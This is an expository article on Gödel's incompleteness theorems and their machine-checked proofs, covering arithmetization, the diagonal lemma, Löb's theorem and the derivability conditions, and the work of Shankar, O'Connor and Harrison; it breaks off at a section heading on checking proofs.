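# Machine-checked proofs of Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the work of arithmetization

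## What the incompleteness theorems say and what a proof has to build

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in January 1931, are two results about the limits of formal proof. The first is that every consistent formal theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that for some sentence in its language, the theory proves neither the sentence nor its negation. The second is that no such theory proves its own consistency.

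Logicians have been checking proofs of these theorems by computer since 1986. They use proof assistants, such as Coq (now Rocq), Isabelle, HOL Light, Lean and Agda, which are programs that accept a proof only after checking every step. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) trace the work from Natarajan Shankar's 1986 proof to their own in Lean. They use "formalize" for expressing a notion inside a formal theory and "mechanize" for carrying out a proof in a proof assistant, though mathematicians often use the two words interchangeably. Mechanizing Gödel's theorems requires a great deal of formalizing, because the proofs depend on what a theory can prove about its own formulas.

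The central argument is short. The logician Peter Smith contrasts the simple proof of the first theorem with the "mostly tedious" work of checking that a given theory meets the proof's conditions.

### Object theory and metatheory

A formal theory consists of a language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. An algorithm must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule; a theory that meets this requirement is called axiomatizable. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A theory T proves a formula φ, written T ⊢ φ, if some proof in T ends with φ. T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if it always proves at least one of the two.

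The usual language of arithmetic has a constant 0, a symbol S for "the next number", and symbols for addition and multiplication. The numeral for 2 is the term S(S(0)), and n̄ stands for the numeral of n. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has seven axioms, which hold for all x and y:

- Sx ≠ 0
- Sx = Sy → x = y
- x ≠ 0 → ∃y (x = Sy)
- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × Sy = (x × y) + x

Peano arithmetic (PA) adds induction: if a formula holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. The theory IΣ1 has the basic laws of arithmetic but allows induction only for the simple formulas known as Σ1, discussed below. The theory R0 has almost no general laws. Its axioms are particular facts such as 2̄ + 3̄ = 5̄ and 2̄ ≠ 3̄ and, for each n, a statement that the numbers below n̄ are exactly 0̄, 1̄ and so on up to the numeral of n − 1.

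Every proof of Gödel's theorems involves an object theory, which the theorem is about, and a metatheory, in which the theorem is proved. For example, the object theory might be PA and the metatheory the type theory behind Lean. Then φ is a sentence of PA, whereas "PA ⊢ φ" is a statement of the metatheory. Readers who confuse the two theories tend to find the second theorem paradoxical. Lean's type theory is far stronger than PA, so a Lean user can prove that PA is consistent. This does not conflict with the second theorem, which rules out only a proof inside PA itself.

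### The two theorems, precisely

A Σ1 formula has the form "there is a number such that…", where a bounded search can check the condition on the number. "Some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" is a Σ1 sentence, and so is "there is a proof of φ". If a Σ1 sentence is true, a search through the numbers will eventually confirm it, and even R0 proves it. But a consistent theory may also prove a false Σ1 sentence. A theory is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true.

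- First theorem, with Gödel's kind of assumption: if T is axiomatizable, Σ1-sound and contains R0, then there is a sentence φ such that T ⊬ φ and T ⊬ ¬φ.
- First theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936: if T is axiomatizable, consistent and contains Q, then there is a sentence φ such that T ⊬ φ and T ⊬ ¬φ.
- Second theorem: if T is axiomatizable, consistent and contains IΣ1, then T ⊬ Con(T), where Con(T) is the arithmetical sentence that expresses "there is no proof of a contradiction in T".

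In 1931, Gödel made the slightly different assumption that T is ω-consistent, meaning that T does not prove "some x has property A" while refuting A for each numeral. His proof needs this only for simple A, where the condition is equivalent to Σ1-soundness.

A theory can be consistent without being Σ1-sound. One example is PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA) added. If PA is consistent, so is this enlarged theory, because by the second theorem PA does not prove Con(PA). But the enlarged theory proves a false Σ1 sentence, namely that PA contains a proof of a contradiction. It also refutes its own Gödel sentence. *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Cheng 2020) states that Gödel's sentence for T is undecidable if and only if T together with Con(T) is consistent. The enlarged theory does not meet this condition. It is still incomplete, but proving this requires Rosser's sentence.

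Both theorems concern what a particular theory T can prove, not truths that nobody can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out that any sentence T leaves open is trivially provable in the theory that adds it to T as an axiom. But the theorem applies to the new theory too, so adding axioms this way never produces a complete theory. Some theories of numbers are complete, such as the theory of addition without multiplication, which an algorithm can also decide.

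### The parts of a proof

A proof of both theorems needs six things, roughly in this order.

1. Syntax with substitution. The prover needs a definition of terms, formulas and proofs, and an operation that puts a term in place of a variable. Careless substitution goes wrong: put y for x in ∃y (y ≠ x), "something differs from x", and the result is the absurd ∃y (y ≠ y). The definition has to exclude such cases, and every later lemma about substitution has to respect the exclusion.

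2. Codes. Each formula and each proof needs a number, and the passage in both directions must be computable. Gödel, in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems I*, gave 0 the number 1 and S the number 3, and sent a string of signs with numbers n₁, n₂, n₃… to the product 2^n₁ · 3^n₂ · 5^n₃ and so on. The numeral S0 thus gets the code 2³ · 3¹ = 24, and SS0 gets 2³ · 3³ · 5¹ = 1080. The numbers soon become absurd. "0 = 0" abbreviates a string of 16 signs in Gödel's system, and its code has 1,016 digits. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, prefers to read a formula as a number in base k, where k is the size of the alphabet. Any such scheme will do for the theorem, though some are much easier to reason about than others. Below, ⌜φ⌝ is the code of φ and, inside a formula, the numeral for that code.

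3. Representability. For every computable relation R there must be a formula ρ such that T proves ρ(n̄) if R holds of n, and T proves ¬ρ(n̄) if it does not. (Computable functions need a similar formula.) This asks only for particular cases. Q proves 2̄ + 3̄ = 3̄ + 2̄ and every other equation of that sort, but it does not prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y.

4. The provability predicate. "x codes a proof of the formula with code y" is a computable relation, so a formula Prf(x, y) represents it. The abbreviation □φ stands for ∃x Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝), which is a Σ1 sentence. Con(T) is ¬□⊥, where ⊥ is some plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. Gödel reached this predicate by a chain of 46 definitions. Oberhoff gets there with a few lines of pseudocode and an appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever is intuitively computable. A proof assistant accepts no such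 appeal unless the user adds it as an axiom.

5. The diagonal lemma. For every formula θ(x) with one free variable there must be a sentence D such that T ⊢ D ↔ θ(⌜D⌝).

6. The derivability conditions, for all sentences φ and ψ:
   - D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
   - D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
   - D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Arithmetization means defining syntax and proof using codes and proving their properties inside T. It covers items 2 to 4 and the proofs of D1 to D3.

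### Building the diagonal sentence

The diagonal lemma needs only the function that substitutes a number into a formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the following construction.

1. Let sub be the function that takes the code of a formula A(x) and a number n, and returns the code of A(n̄). It is computable, so a formula Sub(x, y, z) represents "sub(x, y) = z" in T.
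2. Given θ(x), let B(x) be the formula ∃y (θ(y) ∧ Sub(x, x, y)). In words: the result of substituting x into the formula with code x has the property θ.
3. B(x) is a formula like any other, so it has a code. Let k = ⌜B(x)⌝.
4. Let D be the sentence B(k̄), that is, ∃y (θ(y) ∧ Sub(k̄, k̄, y)).
5. What is sub(k, k)? The formula with code k is B(x), and putting k̄ into it gives B(k̄), which is D. So sub(k, k) = ⌜D⌝. This is a particular computation, and by representability T ⊢ ∀y (Sub(k̄, k̄, y) ↔ y = ⌜D⌝).
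6. Replace Sub(k̄, k̄, y) in D by its equivalent: T ⊢ D ↔ ∃y (θ(y) ∧ y = ⌜D⌝), and therefore T ⊢ D ↔ θ(⌜D⌝).

If θ(x) is "x is even", then T proves that D is equivalent to the statement that D's own code is even. This is not circular. As Gödel explains in a footnote, the sentence is about a formula specified by a definite recipe, and it turns out only afterwards that the recipe produces the sentence itself. The lemma is also weaker than popular accounts suggest, because D and θ(⌜D⌝) are different sentences with different codes, and T proves only that they are equivalent.

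The first theorem now follows. Take θ(x) to be "x is not the code of a provable formula", which gives a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If T ⊢ G, then T ⊢ □G by D1, so T ⊢ ¬G as well, and T is inconsistent. If T ⊢ ¬G, then T ⊢ □G. If T is also Σ1-sound, □G is true, so T proves G and is again inconsistent. But a Σ1-sound theory must be consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including false Σ1 sentences. So if T is Σ1-sound, it proves neither G nor ¬G. This argument uses only D1 of the derivability conditions.

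Rosser removed the appeal to Σ1-soundness by changing the provability predicate. A sentence φ is Rosser-provable if some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence R that T proves equivalent to "R is not Rosser-provable". If T is consistent and proves R, then none of the finitely many numbers below the code of that proof codes a proof of ¬R. T can prove this case by case, so it proves that R is Rosser-provable, and hence proves ¬R. If T is consistent and proves ¬R by a proof with code n, then T can prove case by case that no number up to n codes a proof of R. T therefore proves that any proof of R has a code greater than n, and so comes after a proof of ¬R. This means T proves that R is not Rosser-provable, and hence proves R. Both cases contradict the consistency of T.

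### Löb's theorem, and the second theorem as a special case

The quickest way to prove the second theorem is through a more general result, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. The sentence □φ → φ expresses only that φ holds if it has a proof. T proves this sentence only when it also proves φ, although one might expect a sensible theory to prove it for every φ.

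Assume T satisfies D1, D2 and D3, and apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is the code of a provable formula, then φ". Call the resulting sentence L.

1. T ⊢ □φ → φ (the hypothesis)
2. T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ) (diagonal lemma)
3. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)) (D1, applied to the left-to-right half of line 2)
4. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ) (line 3 and D2)
5. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ) (line 4 and D2 again)
6. T ⊢ □L → □□L (D3)
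7. T ⊢ □L → □φ (lines 5 and 6)
8. T ⊢ □L → φ (lines 7 and 1)
9. T ⊢ L (line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 2)
10. T ⊢ □L (line 9 and D1)
11. T ⊢ φ (lines 8 and 10)

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), Löb's theorem gives T ⊢ ⊥, and T is inconsistent.

Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin. Gödel's G is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin had asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. It does, because T ⊢ □H → H by the choice of H, and H then follows by line 11.

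The eleven lines contain no codes, prime numbers or substitution, and a proof assistant checks them with very little help. Everything difficult about the second theorem is in proving D2 and D3, which these lines cite.

### Why D2 and D3 cost more than D1

The "if… then" in D1 belongs to the metatheory and relates two facts about T. If T proves φ, then a proof exists whose code is a particular number p, and representability gives T ⊢ Prf(p̄, ⌜φ⌝), hence T ⊢ □φ. T only has to verify a calculation about p, which even R0 can do, however large p is.

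In D2, the implications are part of the sentence that T must prove. The mathematical content is trivial, since joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as a last line gives a proof of ψ. But T must prove the general statement that, for all numbers x and y, if x codes a proof of φ → ψ and y codes a proof of φ, then some z codes a proof of ψ. This takes general laws about coded sequences, such as that any two can be joined and that the joined sequence has the right entries, and proving these laws in arithmetic takes induction. This is why the second theorem above requires IΣ1, while the first requires only R0.

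D3 requires T itself to prove a version of D1. For a variable x, T must prove that if x codes a proof of φ, then some number codes a proof of Prf(x̄, ⌜φ⌝), where x̄ is the numeral for the value of x. T therefore needs a formula for the function that sends a number to the code of its numeral, and a proof by induction that verifying a calculation always succeeds. The usual approach is to prove σ → □σ in T for every Σ1 sentence σ, as Lawrence Paulson did in Isabelle.

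D3 needs a separate proof, because applying D1 to the sentence □φ gives only the rule that if T ⊢ □φ, then T ⊢ □□φ. D3 is an implication that T must prove even when T proves neither side. For example, a Σ1-sound T does not prove □⊥, so the rule does not apply when φ = ⊥. D3 still requires T to prove that if a contradiction has a proof, then the existence of that proof has a proof.

Solomon Feferman's work of 1960 suggests a predicate that satisfies D1 and D2 but, if PA is consistent, not D3. Let PA_n be the part of PA whose axioms have codes up to n, and read □′φ as "for some n, PA_n is consistent and proves φ". D1 holds for □′ because PA proves the consistency of each of its finite parts, as Cheng records. D2 holds because, if PA_n proves φ → ψ and PA_m proves φ, the larger of the two parts is consistent by assumption and proves both, and therefore ψ. PA also proves ¬□′⊥, because no consistent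 theory proves a contradiction. If D3 held too, the eleven lines would turn this into a proof of ⊥ in PA, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

Since PA is consistent, □′ is true of exactly the same sentences as □. For the first theorem, any formula works if it correctly identifies the provable sentences in a form T can verify. For the second theorem, it also matters how the formula defines them. The second theorem also fails for Rosser's predicate. If T refutes a sentence, T also proves that the sentence is not Rosser-provable. T refutes ⊥, so it proves its own "consistency" in Rosser's sense.

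### From Gödel's sketch to Hilbert and Bernays

Gödel announced the first theorem in a discussion at a conference in Königsberg on 7 September 1930. John von Neumann was in the audience, and on 20 November he wrote to Gödel that he had found a remarkable corollary, the unprovability of consistency. Gödel had already stated this result in an abstract published in October, and had submitted the full paper three days before von Neumann's letter.

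Gödel's paper contains only a sketch of the second theorem's proof, which Richard Zach sets out in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*. The argument that T does not prove G assumes only that T is consistent. Carrying out that argument inside T gives T ⊢ Con(T) → G. A proof of Con(T) in T would then yield a proof of G, which the first theorem rules out. All the difficulty is in carrying out the argument inside T, which Gödel did not do in the paper. The "I" at the end of his title indicated that a sequel would follow, but Braithwaite (1962), introducing an English translation, notes that it never appeared. By Zach's account, Gödel never wrote it because logicians had soon accepted the result without it.

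David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939, in the second volume of their *Grundlagen der Mathematik*. Bernays wrote most of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proof covered one specific theory and relied on a rather awkward set of conditions on the provability predicate, which were technical lemmas made for that proof. In 1955, Löb replaced them with D1, D2 and D3. His conditions made the argument from the predicate to the theorem short, but anyone using a new theory or a new coding still has to verify them for the resulting predicate.

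## Shankar's proof of the first theorem in the Boyer–Moore prover

Natarajan Shankar completed the first machine-checked proof of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986, in his doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin. He used the Boyer–Moore prover, which Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore had been developing since the early 1970s to prove facts about functions written in the programming language Lisp. His book *Metamathematics, Machines, and Goedel's Proof* (1994) describes this work and a machine-checked proof of the Church–Rosser theorem, a basic result about the lambda calculus.

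### The theorem and its object theory

Shankar's object theory is Z2, a theory of hereditarily finite sets that he took from a 1966 book by Paul Cohen. A hereditarily finite set is a finite set whose members are finite, whose members' members are finite, and so on down to the empty set. Examples are ∅, {∅} and {∅, {∅}}. Such theories come in several equivalent versions. Paulson, in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, writes 0 for the empty set and x ⊳ y for the set x with y added as a member, and gives these axioms:

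- z = 0 ↔ ∀x (x ∉ z)
- z = x ⊳ y ↔ ∀u (u ∈ z ↔ u ∈ x ∨ u = y)
- φ(0) ∧ ∀x∀y (φ(x) ∧ φ(y) → φ(x ⊳ y)) → ∀x φ(x), for every formula φ

The third line is induction for sets. If a property holds of the empty set, and holds of x ⊳ y whenever it holds of x and y, then it holds of every set. The natural numbers are among these sets, where each n is the set {0, 1, …, n − 1}. As Paulson notes, this theory and PA can each interpret the other, so they have the same strength. The advantage of sets is that ordered pairs and finite sequences are easy to define.

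Shankar proved that if T is Z2 with finitely many axioms added, and T is consistent, then there is a sentence φ such that T ⊬ φ and T ⊬ ¬φ. In *The Statement of the Incompleteness Theorem*, Shankar (1994) points out that this is Rosser's form of the result, which assumes consistency rather than Gödel's ω-consistency.

O'Connor (2005) reports the restriction to finitely many added axioms in *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, where he compares Shankar's proof with his own. Because of this restriction, the theorem still applies after any finite number of steps that each add an undecidable sentence as an axiom, but not to the theory that adds all of these sentences at once. Shankar's object logic also lets a user define new function and relation symbols if the required proofs are supplied. Such definitions add no new theorems about the old symbols, but O'Connor observes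 that the theorem comes without a machine-checked proof of this.

### How the prover works

The metatheory is the logic of the prover, one version of which is called Nqthm. In *Towards Mechanical Metamathematics*, Shankar (1985) describes it as a first-order logic with equality but without quantifiers. Its basic objects are symbols, natural numbers and lists. Users define functions on these objects by recursion, and the prover accepts a definition only if some measure of the arguments gets smaller with every recursive call. This guarantees that every function terminates and gives the prover a kind of induction that is likely to work for theorems about the function.

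A variable in a theorem stands for any object, so the logic can express "for all x" when it applies to the whole statement. It cannot directly express "there is a y", so the user must define a function that computes a suitable y from x and prove that it does so. Every claim of the form "this formula has a proof" therefore required Shankar to define a function that constructs the proof.

After the user enters a proposed lemma, the prover works without further intervention. It simplifies, rewrites using earlier lemmas, generalizes and tries induction. If it fails, the user reads its commentary on the attempt, looks for a missing intermediate fact, and has the prover establish that first. The user can also attach hints to a lemma, such as which induction to use or which definitions not to expand.

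The prover had already been used to prove substantial theorems, including the uniqueness of prime factorizations, Fermat's theorem and the unsolvability of the halting problem (Boyer and Moore, *Proof-Checking, Theorem-Proving, and Program Verification*, 1983). According to the University of Texas at Austin's *The Boyer-Moore Theorem Prover (NQTHM)*, the prover's developers regarded Lisp as a convenient logic for formalizing other systems. Shankar began the project at their suggestion.

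### Formulas and proofs as lists

Lisp suits this task because a formula is already a nested structure, and so is a Lisp list. Shankar represents ¬A by the list (NOT A), A ∨ B by (OR A B), and ∃x A by (FORSOME x A). The formula ∃y ¬(x = y), for example, becomes

(FORSOME y (NOT (EQUAL x y)))

where each variable is itself a pair consisting of the symbol X and an index number. To find out whether a formula is a negation, a function looks at the first element of the list. With Gödel's prime-power codes, the same question requires factorizing a number. A short recursive function, FORMULA, tests whether a list is a well-formed formula, and the prover can reason about formulas by the same induction it uses for other lists.

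Shankar calls substitution the easiest operation to get wrong. His function SUBST replaces the free occurrences of a variable with a new term, and a separate test, FREE-FOR, detects the cases where this would go wrong. FREE-FOR collects the bound variables whose quantifiers cover a free occurrence of the variable being replaced, and checks that none of them occurs in the new term. In the earlier example of substituting y for x in ∃y (y ≠ x), the quantifier on y covers x and the new term contains y, so the test fails.

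The logic itself comes from Joseph Shoenfield's textbook *Mathematical Logic*. It has five kinds of axiom, such as ¬A ∨ A, and five rules of inference. A formal proof is a list of four items:

1. a label showing whether the last step is an axiom or the use of a rule
2. hints that identify the axiom or rule and the formulas involved
3. the conclusion
4. the proof or proofs of the premises

The function PRF checks such a list. One of the rules, Cut, gives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. To check a Cut step, PRF confirms that the two smaller proofs end in formulas of the right form, then calls itself on each proof. The function PROVES takes a proof and a formula and returns true if the proof is correct and ends with that formula.

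The complete definition of provability takes up a few pages of Lisp, and anyone can run it. Shankar's 1985 paper covers only the underlying logic. For the incompleteness theorem, he used a checker for proofs in Z2.

### Derived rules and the tautology theorem

Shoenfield's rules are so few that even trivial inferences take several steps. Before working on incompleteness, Shankar therefore proved that various larger steps always reduce to the basic ones.

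Shankar's first example is the rule that gives B ∨ A from A ∨ B. The function COMMUT-PROOF takes a proof of A ∨ B, adds the axiom ¬A ∨ A, and applies Cut, which yields B ∨ A. The prover established that if PF proves A ∨ B, then the output of COMMUT-PROOF proves B ∨ A. Shankar then turned off expansion of COMMUT-PROOF's definition, so later proofs could use the rule without going through its derivation again.

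The most ambitious derived rule was the tautology theorem. A tautology is a formula that comes out true however one assigns truth values to its smallest parts, and the theorem is that every tautology has a formal proof. Shankar wrote a function that tests whether a disjunction A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₙ is a tautology by taking the disjuncts apart:

- B ∨ C becomes two separate disjuncts, B and C.
- ¬¬B becomes B.
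- ¬(B ∨ C) gives two disjunctions to test, one with ¬B in its place and one with ¬C.
- When only atoms and negated atoms remain, the disjunction is a tautology if some atom appears together with its negation.

A second function follows the same recursion and builds a formal proof. If the test ends with an atom and its negation, the proof starts from the axiom ¬A ∨ A. At each earlier stage, the function turns the proofs of the simpler disjunctions into a proof of the disjunction they came from. Shankar also had to prove that the test agrees with truth tables, so he defined a function that finds a falsifying assignment whenever the test fails.

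Shankar describes an intermediate lemma about rearranging disjunctions as extremely difficult to prove. The lemma is that if A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₘ has a proof and every Aᵢ appears among B₁, …, Bₙ, then B₁ ∨ … ∨ Bₙ has a proof. A reader would accept this at once on paper, but the basic rules for disjunctions only add a disjunct, merge two identical ones, regroup or cut, so every reordering has to be derived from those operations.

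The tautology theorem took about 200 definitions and lemmas. Shankar spent about four weeks listing them in advance and another three or four getting the prover to accept them, with only a few changes to his plan. He found a few small gaps in Shoenfield's outline but no mistakes.

The prover handled the case analysis and symbol manipulation inside each lemma, while Shankar supplied the definitions and the order of the argument. It proved the commutativity rule without a hint. For the case of the rearrangement lemma with a single starting disjunct, it needed only an instruction not to expand FORMULA. Shankar had to specify the induction for the general case and for the tautology theorem. O'Connor quotes Shankar's remark that the prover needs a "well-chosen sequence of lemmas" and concludes that a Boyer–Moore user provides much the same information as someone who writes out a proof in Coq.

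Shankar could not use the tautology theorem directly, because later lemmas concern formulas such as ¬A ∨ A for an arbitrary A, and the tautology test needs a specific formula to take apart. He solved this with the truth-table function, which translates formal "or" and "not" into the "or" and "not" of the Boyer–Moore logic. The prover could then recognize ¬A ∨ A as a tautology of its own logic for any A.

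The theorem guarantees that a formal proof exists, so nobody needs to build it, which saves a lot of computation. In one trial, the tautology test took 0.1 seconds, while building and checking the corresponding formal proof took 12 minutes. Shankar warned against giving this comparison much weight because his proof checker was inefficient. In simpler examples, the formal proof took between 100 and 600 times as long as the test.

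### From Lisp to Z2

So far Z2 has been only an object of study, but the first theorem also requires it to represent computations, including the one that checks Z2's own proofs. Arithmetization begins here, although the codes are sets and require no arithmetic of primes. A Lisp list can be encoded as nested ordered pairs, which are themselves sets.

Sets also give a direct way to describe recursion. Take the function that returns the length of a list. To express in set theory that the list (a b) has length 2, one can assert that there is a finite set s with these properties:

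- s contains the pair ⟨(a b), 2⟩.
- Every pair in s is either ⟨( ), 0⟩ or has the form ⟨x, n + 1⟩, where s also contains ⟨x′, n⟩ and x′ is x without its first element.

The theory can verify that the set {⟨(a b), 2⟩, ⟨(b), 1⟩, ⟨( ), 0⟩} meets both conditions. It can also prove, by following the pairs down to the empty list, that no set meeting the second condition assigns another length to (a b). The same method works for any recursive program on any input for which it halts.

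The language of arithmetic has no sets to hold the pairs, so a single number or a pair of numbers has to encode the whole history of the computation. Doing this with only addition and multiplication requires Gödel's β-function. O'Connor, who had to construct this function, says Shankar's task was somewhat easier partly because it did not require it.

### The undecidable sentence

Once a theory T represents programs, a program can replace Rosser's provability predicate. Let SEARCH be a program that takes a sentence φ and goes through all possible proofs in order. It returns "yes" if it first finds a proof of φ, returns "no" if it first finds a proof of ¬φ, and otherwise runs forever. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence U that T proves equivalent to "SEARCH returns 'no' on ⌜U⌝". Rosser's argument then shows that a consistent T proves neither U nor ¬U.

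The Boyer–Moore prover would reject SEARCH as a definition because it may run forever. One remedy is to treat the program as a list and define an interpreter that always terminates because it runs the program for at most n steps. The logic also cannot express "there is a proof", so the two halves of the argument have to become functions, one to turn any proof of U into a proof of ¬U and one to do the reverse.

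Shankar had hoped to carry out the project without changing the prover, but O'Connor reports that Shankar made some improvements to it. Anyone who accepts the result has to trust the whole prover, including those changes. Shankar's reasons for trusting it in 1985 were that it was widely used, well tested and well documented.

### Why the second theorem was still out of reach

Shankar did not prove the second theorem. Paulson gave the first machine-checked proof of it, in Isabelle, also using hereditarily finite sets. The derived rules show how much more the second theorem requires. Shankar's theorem about COMMUT-PROOF is a fact about Z2, proved in the Boyer–Moore logic using the prover's automatic induction. For D2 and D3, Z2 itself would have to prove facts of this kind, without Lisp lists or the prover's heuristics. Shankar's Lisp functions would have to be redefined as formulas whose general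 properties Z2 could prove.

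## O'Connor's and Harrison's proofs of the first theorem for arithmetic

Shankar could keep formulas in Lisp lists and computations in finite sets, but a proof for arithmetic has to encode both as numbers. Russell O'Connor carried out such a proof in Coq, mostly following Richard Hodel's textbook *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic*, and published it in 2005. John Harrison proved a version of the theorem in his own proof assistant, HOL Light, using an argument about truth that avoids much of the work in O'Connor's proof. Paulson dates both proofs to 2004.

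### The theorem O'Connor proved

O'Connor's theorem concerns extensions of NN, a theory with the symbols 0, S, +, × and <. Six of its nine axioms are those of Q without the axiom that every number except 0 is a successor. The other three concern order, and hold for all x and y:

- ¬(x < 0)
- x < Sy → x = y ∨ x < y
- x < y ∨ x = y ∨ y < x

NN is in effect PA without induction. Neither NN nor Q is strictly weaker than the other, but O'Connor notes that both prove the few lemmas his argument needs.

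Let T be a set of axioms in the language of NN that meets three conditions:

1. T contains the axioms of NN.
2. T can express its own axioms. That is, for some formula α(x), T ⊢ α(⌜ψ⌝) whenever ψ is an axiom of T, and T ⊢ ¬α(⌜ψ⌝) whenever ψ is any other formula.
3. Every formula either is or is not an axiom of T.

Then there is a sentence φ such that if T ⊢ φ or T ⊢ ¬φ, T is inconsistent.

This is Rosser's form of the theorem. Unlike Shankar's version, it allows infinitely many added axioms, though it does not allow new symbols.

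Textbooks usually require an algorithm that recognizes the axioms of T. Condition 2 is weaker, so O'Connor did not have to define "algorithm" in Coq. He points out that a theorem of Alfred Tarski also follows. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is consistent, complete and contains NN, so it must fail condition 2. Therefore, no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences. Harrison instead derives incompleteness from Tarski's theorem.

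### What "constructive" adds

Condition 3 would be trivial in classical logic, but Coq's logic is constructive, so a proof of "A or B" has to establish one of the two. Condition 3 therefore requires a way to decide whether a formula is an axiom. O'Connor needs this for Rosser's argument, which involves searching the numbers below the code of one proof for a proof of the opposite sentence. Checking whether a number codes a proof in T includes checking that the formulas it uses as axioms are axioms of T.

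In return, the Coq proof contains a method for constructing φ and a method for turning any proof of φ or ¬φ into a proof of any formula. A computer could in principle run the first method and print φ. O'Connor gives two reasons why he did not do this. He had stated the existence of φ in a part of Coq from which the system does not extract programs, a mistake he thought fairly easy to fix. The more serious obstacle is the length of φ, which contains the numeral for the code of most of itself, and the numeral for one million has a million S's.

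Constructive logic also made it harder to apply the theorem to PA. Coq can prove that PA is consistent by showing that the natural numbers satisfy PA's axioms. But PA uses classical logic, so it proves φ ∨ ¬φ for every φ, while Coq cannot prove every such statement about the natural numbers. O'Connor solved this with a double negation translation, which turns each formula φ into one that Coq can prove whenever PA proves φ.

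### Formulas as numbers

O'Connor's codes use Georg Cantor's pairing function, which combines two numbers into one:

cPair(a, b) = a + (1 + 2 + … + (a + b))

The pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) get the numbers 0 to 5, and every number codes exactly one pair. Decoding a number therefore requires no facts about prime factorization.

The code of a formula pairs a label for its kind with the codes of its parts. The label is 0 for an equation, 1 for an implication, 2 for a negation and 3 for a universal quantification, so ¬A has the code cPair(2, ⌜A⌝). O'Connor's function for coding proofs works the same way.

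*ゲーデルの不完全性定理の形式証明を読む* (2022), a Japanese walkthrough of O'Connor's code, gives the numbers he assigned to the symbols. With these, the term 0 has code 14, and the formula 0 = 0 has code 88,410, far smaller than its code in Gödel's scheme. But pairing roughly squares the numbers, so the codes of numerals grow very fast. S0 has code 7,629, and SS0 has a code of about 424 trillion. The sentence φ contains a far longer numeral.

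### Substitution under quantifiers

The next step is to show that the operations on formulas correspond to primitive recursive functions on codes. Primitive recursive functions are built from zero, the successor function and functions that return one of their arguments, by composition and primitive recursion. Primitive recursion computes f(n + 1) from n and f(n). These functions always halt because the recursion counts down to 0.

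Most operations on formulas fit this pattern with a small extension, course-of-values recursion, in which f(n) may use the value of f at any number below n. A formula's parts have smaller codes than the formula, so a function can call itself on the parts. Substitution does not fit the pattern because of bound variables.

Shankar's test FREE-FOR detected when a quantifier would capture a variable in the new term. O'Connor's substitution function instead renames the bound variable. To substitute a term s for xᵢ in ∀xⱼ φ when s contains xⱼ, it first replaces xⱼ in φ with a variable xₖ that differs from xᵢ and is not free in φ or s. It then substitutes s for xᵢ in the result. The second substitution acts on a formula that was not part of the original formula.

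O'Connor's definition of substitution first caused trouble because Coq accepts a recursive definition only if it can check that the recursion ends. O'Connor had to prove that substitution never changes the depth of a formula, so that each recursive call acts on a shallower formula than the one before. Paulson reports that O'Connor proved three basic lemmas about substitution together, in an induction of 1,900 lines. One of them states that two substitutions can be done in either order if neither substituted term contains the variable that the other replaces. O'Connor later thought that replacing all variables simultaneously would have removed many of these difficulties, because the recursive calls would then act only on parts of the original formula.

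The second time was with codes, where simultaneous substitution would not have been enough. For example, substituting a term that contains x₁ to x₉ for x₀ in the formula ∀x₁ (x₁ = x₀), whose code is 108, requires renaming the bound variable to x₁₀ or higher. If it becomes x₁₀, the next call acts on the formula x₁₀ = x₀, whose code is 1,272,810. Course-of-values recursion does not allow this, because the new code is larger than 108. With simultaneous substitution, the input also includes a list of replacements, and each renaming makes the list longer.

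O'Connor's solution was to search for a record of the whole computation:

1. He defined a trace of a substitution, which is a finite tree with a node for the input and output of each recursive call. A number can code this tree.
2. He proved that a primitive recursive function can check whether a number codes a correct trace.
3. He found a primitive recursive function that computes, from the input, an upper limit on the code of the trace.
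4. He defined a function that tries every number up to the limit, finds the trace and reads off the result. He also proved that the search always succeeds.

The limit in step 3 is essential because an unbounded search is not primitive recursive. This is an impractical way to compute a substitution, but the theorem requires only that the function exists and has the right properties.

O'Connor chose named variables because familiar definitions make it easier for readers to see that the final theorem is the one they expect, but this choice required constant work on renaming. He later suggested that de Bruijn indices, which replace variable names with numbers that count quantifiers, might have been better. He also found it difficult to replace the "…" in textbook proofs with recursive functions, since the textbook does not give the induction hypotheses needed to reason about those functions.

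### Checking proofs

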